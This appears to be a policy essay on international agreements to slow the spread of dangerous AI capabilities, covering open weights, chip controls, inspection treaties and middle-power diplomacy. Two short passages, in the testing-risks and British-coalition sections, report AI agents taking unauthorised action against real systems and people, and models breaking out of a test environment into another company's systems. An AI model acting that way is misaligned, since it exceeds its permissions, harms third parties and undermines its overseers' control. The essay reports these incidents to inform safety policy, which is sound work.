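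| Who has the capability | Months if Chinese developers publish weights | Months if nobody publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | 0 | 0 |
| The United States and China | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| Several other states | 6–9, by downloading | 18–26, by training |
| Anyone with a rack of AI chips | 6–9 | Years, unless someone leaks or steals the weights |
| Anyone with a powerful home computer | About 14 | Years, unless someone leaks or steals the weights |

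The figure for home computers comes from Epoch AI, which found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The lag may be longer for hacking, because a long attack takes far more computation than answering a test question.

When developers publish weights, other governments get a capability at the same time as everyone else, so there is no period in which ten governments could contain it by agreement. Keeping the weights closed would confine it to the United States and China for another nine to 20 months. The decision to publish weights therefore matters more for an agreement on dangerous capabilities than whether South Korea or France catches up.

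Those extra months could be very useful. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies repair their vulnerable systems at a steady pace and need 18 months to finish. After six to nine months, a third to a half of the systems are safe. If the weights stay closed, they finish the repairs before other states have the capability.

Events in October suggest that defenders need more time than they have had. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws called "Black October" and reports that emergency responders were overstretched. Lambert takes this partly as a good sign, because more people are finding and repairing flaws. But that same month, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the repairs.

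### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to make society harder to harm, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability away from bad actors permanently. In hacking, defenders would use the best closed models to find and repair flaws while attackers still have weaker models.

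The falling cost of training, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, supports this view. Suppose a treaty forbids unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations because models of that size can do something dangerous. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, the limit has to fall to about 4 × 10^24 after three years to cover the same capability. After six years it has to be

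10^26 / 2^9 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations,

which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. About 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much in three months. Inspectors who began with a few dozen companies would end up having to watch university departments and small firms all over the world.

Adaptation works less well where defence is slow or expensive. A company can repair software within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population would take any government more than six months. If attacks remain much cheaper than defences, the buffer only postpones the harm. New capabilities also appear every few months, so defenders have to prepare for several at once.

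Limits on capabilities can still be worthwhile if they lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to such limits, which is more convincing than treating it as a replacement. An agreement that fails to stop a capability from spreading may still do a lot of good by delaying the spread for a year. Delay is probably worth more for biology, where defences take longest, than for hacking.

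Western security agencies already seem to doubt that they can prevent the spread of hacking capabilities. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean the agencies have judged that nobody can now restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users.

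### The states an agreement needs

The number of states an agreement needs depends on what it forbids. A ban on building a capability has to bind whoever could build it first, which for now means companies in the United States and possibly China, while a ban on publishing it has to bind everyone who could match it before the ban is due to end. The earlier estimate gives about a 12 percent chance that another state will come within six months of the public frontier in 2027 or 2028, and a 59 percent chance that one will come within twelve months. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably be enough to delay publication by six months, but a delay of several years would need many more signatories.

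A ban on using a capability would have to reach everyone who has the weights and the hardware. Police and people who secure networks would do most of that work, and a treaty could do little more than help them cooperate.

### A deal between the United States and China

The smallest agreement would require the United States and China each to stop their companies from publishing models above an agreed level of danger. It assumes that other states will be unable to train such models themselves for a meaningful period. On current evidence, that assumption is reasonable for about a year after a capability appears and increasingly doubtful after that.

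Both governments have some of the powers they would need, as the American order of June 2026 and China's proposed export rules show. The deal could consist of two domestic rules, each of which stays in force as long as the other does. Breaches would be easy to detect, because anyone can see that a model has been published. A ban on training would require inspections that neither government is likely to accept.

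The two countries would give up different things, however. Chinese companies win users abroad by releasing open weights, while the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. Beijing might see the deal as an American attempt to remove China's main commercial advantage. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more nuclear states. But China may not mind if its models spread, and may even welcome it.

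China has its own reason to agree, since criminals can use a published model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Experts from both countries have discussed AI and national security since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants consider whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by groups such as terrorists. A deal limited to such misuse would be easier to reach because it would not restrict either government's own use of AI, but it would do nothing about attacks by the two states themselves.

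### Control through chip suppliers

The states that supply advanced chips could refuse to sell large numbers of them to any buyer that does not accept safety rules. The United States and Taiwan would be essential, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to help. This approach depends on dangerous models continuing to need more chips than a buyer can get without the suppliers' permission.

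Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium because they are very hard to make and only a few companies can make them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on a scarce physical material, though it still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

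But a developer needs a large cluster only once, to train a model that others can then copy. Many chips are already beyond the suppliers' control. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 smuggled chips are in China, which would be enough for six clusters of 100,000. Since a given capability needs less computing every year, a state that cannot buy 100,000 chips now may later need only a few thousand.

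Chip controls can still slow the spread of the newest capabilities, because these appear first in the largest models, and the chips those models need are the hardest to hide. Suppliers could therefore gain time while a capability is new, even if they cannot contain it later. This suits a policy of lengthening adaptation buffers.

Countries that buy chips would also have to believe the rules were about safety. In an interview with Wiblin, Toner said there was little clarity or agreement in Washington about the goal of its chip controls, and that many people supported them simply because they would hurt China. A buyer has little reason to accept inspections under a system that might exist to protect American companies from competition.

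### A broad treaty with inspections

If many countries will eventually be able to train dangerous models, all of them need to accept limits. A broad treaty could set those limits and create an agency to inspect large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. This approach depends on inspectors being able to find dangerous training runs. They probably can at first, because a frontier cluster uses too much electricity to hide easily.

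Inspections work much less well once a model exists. IAEA inspectors can detect a possible theft of nuclear material by weighing and counting what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that no one can detect misuse or verify use of capable models on local hardware, so an approach based on nuclear verification is no longer sufficient.

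If inspectors could catch a dangerous model before its developer released it, they would not need to find every copy. They could check large training runs and have experts test the resulting models, while society adapted to any dangerous ones that got through. Nuclear inspections have been worthwhile even though they did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb.

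Slow negotiations may be a bigger problem than imperfect inspections. Governments usually need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, while a hacking capability can become public in nine months. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study's prediction that meaningful global coordination will come only after a cross-border AI crisis, partly because private companies hold most of the information about what their models can do. They also note that few regions helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. None of the eleven non-member states involved was in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

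A treaty would therefore need a procedure for adding new capabilities quickly, without a new negotiation for each one. Governments could also draft the text in advance, so that it is ready if a crisis makes them willing to sign.

### A coalition started by middle powers

Middle powers could agree on rules among themselves and apply them to every model sold in their markets, without waiting for the United States or China. This approach depends on frontier capability spreading slowly enough that most countries remain customers, and on their business mattering to the companies that sell to them.

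Leicht doubts that such efforts can restrain the leading developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that international instruments cannot bind the United States because it treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. He also points to repeated delays in implementing the EU's AI Act and the political difficulty of enforcing it against American companies. He would focus on how countries use AI models.

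Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but think these states can develop the tools any treaty would need, including legal definitions, tests and channels for reporting serious incidents. None of this requires prior agreement on which capabilities to ban.

Nuclear history gives this some support. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously backed its proposal in 1961. This led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only after the two superpowers decided they wanted one. A middle-power coalition could similarly prepare an agreement that the United States and China later adopt, but it could not replace them.

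### What middle powers have to bargain with

The best-known source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall much further behind Nvidia if it cannot buy foreign memory.

These levers differ in how quickly they work. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, factories could keep making chips with the machines they already have, and most of the shortage would come years later. Every new AI chip needs memory, so a Korean embargo on memory would reduce production as soon as stocks ran out, probably within months. A supplier of AI models can cut off its foreign customers in a day, as the United States did in June.

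Either embargo would also hurt the country that imposed it. South Korea depends on memory exports and on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold. This leverage is therefore more useful for winning specific concessions, such as guaranteed access to a model or early warning of a new capability, than for forcing the United States to stop developing AI. It would work best if the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan acted together, but Washington could offer each a separate deal.

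Testing institutes are another asset, and may be easier to use. AISI has tested frontier models since 2023, and its joint assessment with CAISI gave other governments an account of Kimi K3 that did not depend on Moonshot or its competitors. But the assessment came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, and neither institute could delay publication.

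Schwab and colleagues find the same weakness in almost every testing body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied: outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to cover what people do with an AI system as what the system can do, so authorities often have to wait for harm before they can act.

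Testing also carries risks. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A new institute would need secure facilities as well as good researchers before any company should trust it with a dangerous model.

The third asset is access to markets, especially the EU's. Researchers disagree about how much EU rules affect models sold elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra documents that European law requires. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. For dangerous capabilities, the second argument is stronger, because a company that removes an ability from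 a model before release usually removes it for everyone. Market rules have little effect on an open-weight developer that earns nothing in Europe, though they can bind European companies that offer its model as a service.

### Whether more national models would help

Each additional country with frontier models makes an agreement harder to keep. Suppose every such country has a 95 percent chance of going a year without publishing or losing a dangerous model, and that these chances are independent. With two countries, the chance that both succeed is 0.95², or about 90 percent. With seven, the chance that all succeed is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent.

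National programmes may be especially likely to release their model weights. Most have done so or plan to, because openness helps local companies and justifies spending public money. This is harmless while the models are weak. But releasing a near-frontier model from South Korea or France could be dangerous, and a ministry that had promised an open model would be embarrassed to withhold it.

National models could also strengthen restraint. A country that trains large models has engineers who understand what inspectors should look for and something to offer in return for concessions. A country that depends entirely on foreign models may fear that any safety rule will become an excuse to cut it off. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier AI as increasingly important for national cyber defence, which makes that fear harder to dismiss.

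The United States and China could reduce the demand for national models by promising other countries reliable access to theirs, as American protection reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. This bargain could work better for AI than it did for nuclear technology. Civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to start weapons programmes, but a country learns much less about making a model by renting one, except through distillation. The promise has to be credible, however, and the June order made it less credible.

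On balance, more frontier developers would probably weaken restraint, mainly by adding more places from which weights could leak. Modest national models do little harm and give governments useful expertise. Governments could sensibly make public funding conditional on letting an outside institute test each model before its developer publishes the weights, and stop publication if the model crosses an agreed threshold.

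### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit any capability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported after a three-day summit in Washington in September that the two governments would create a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The governments could use such a channel to warn each other that a dangerous model had escaped or leaked, but it would not prevent either country from making one.

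Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement concerns how the two armed forces use AI and has little to do with the spread of AI capability to other states. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Better-established news organisations would need to confirm the guardrails and their content before anyone could rely on them.

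Chips remain the main dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the summit, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The supplier design is hard to combine with a deal between the two governments because Beijing already regards American chip controls as hostile.

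A broad treaty looks further away. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July Xi promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new Chinese-backed body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says observers view it as a rival to American-led efforts. If countries have to choose between two blocs, neither bloc could write rules that bind both leading developers.

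Britain is a plausible organiser of a smaller coalition. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, where the United States and China signed a joint declaration, and AISI already works closely with its American counterpart. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Chatham House's advice to Britain starts from the view that governments should have paid more attention to this incident when they were arguing that month about whose models to use.

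Members of a British-led group could start with shared tests for hacking and biology, a common threshold for warning one another, and a promise to test models from their national programmes before publishing them. The group could then ask Chinese and American developers for a few weeks' access before they release weights. Z.ai's limited release of GLM-5.3 in August suggests that a Chinese company may accept a delay of that length, at least when it chooses the testers. The group would have no legal power over Z.ai or Moonshot, so it would need to offer them something, such as a safety rating that helps them sell to European and Asian governments.
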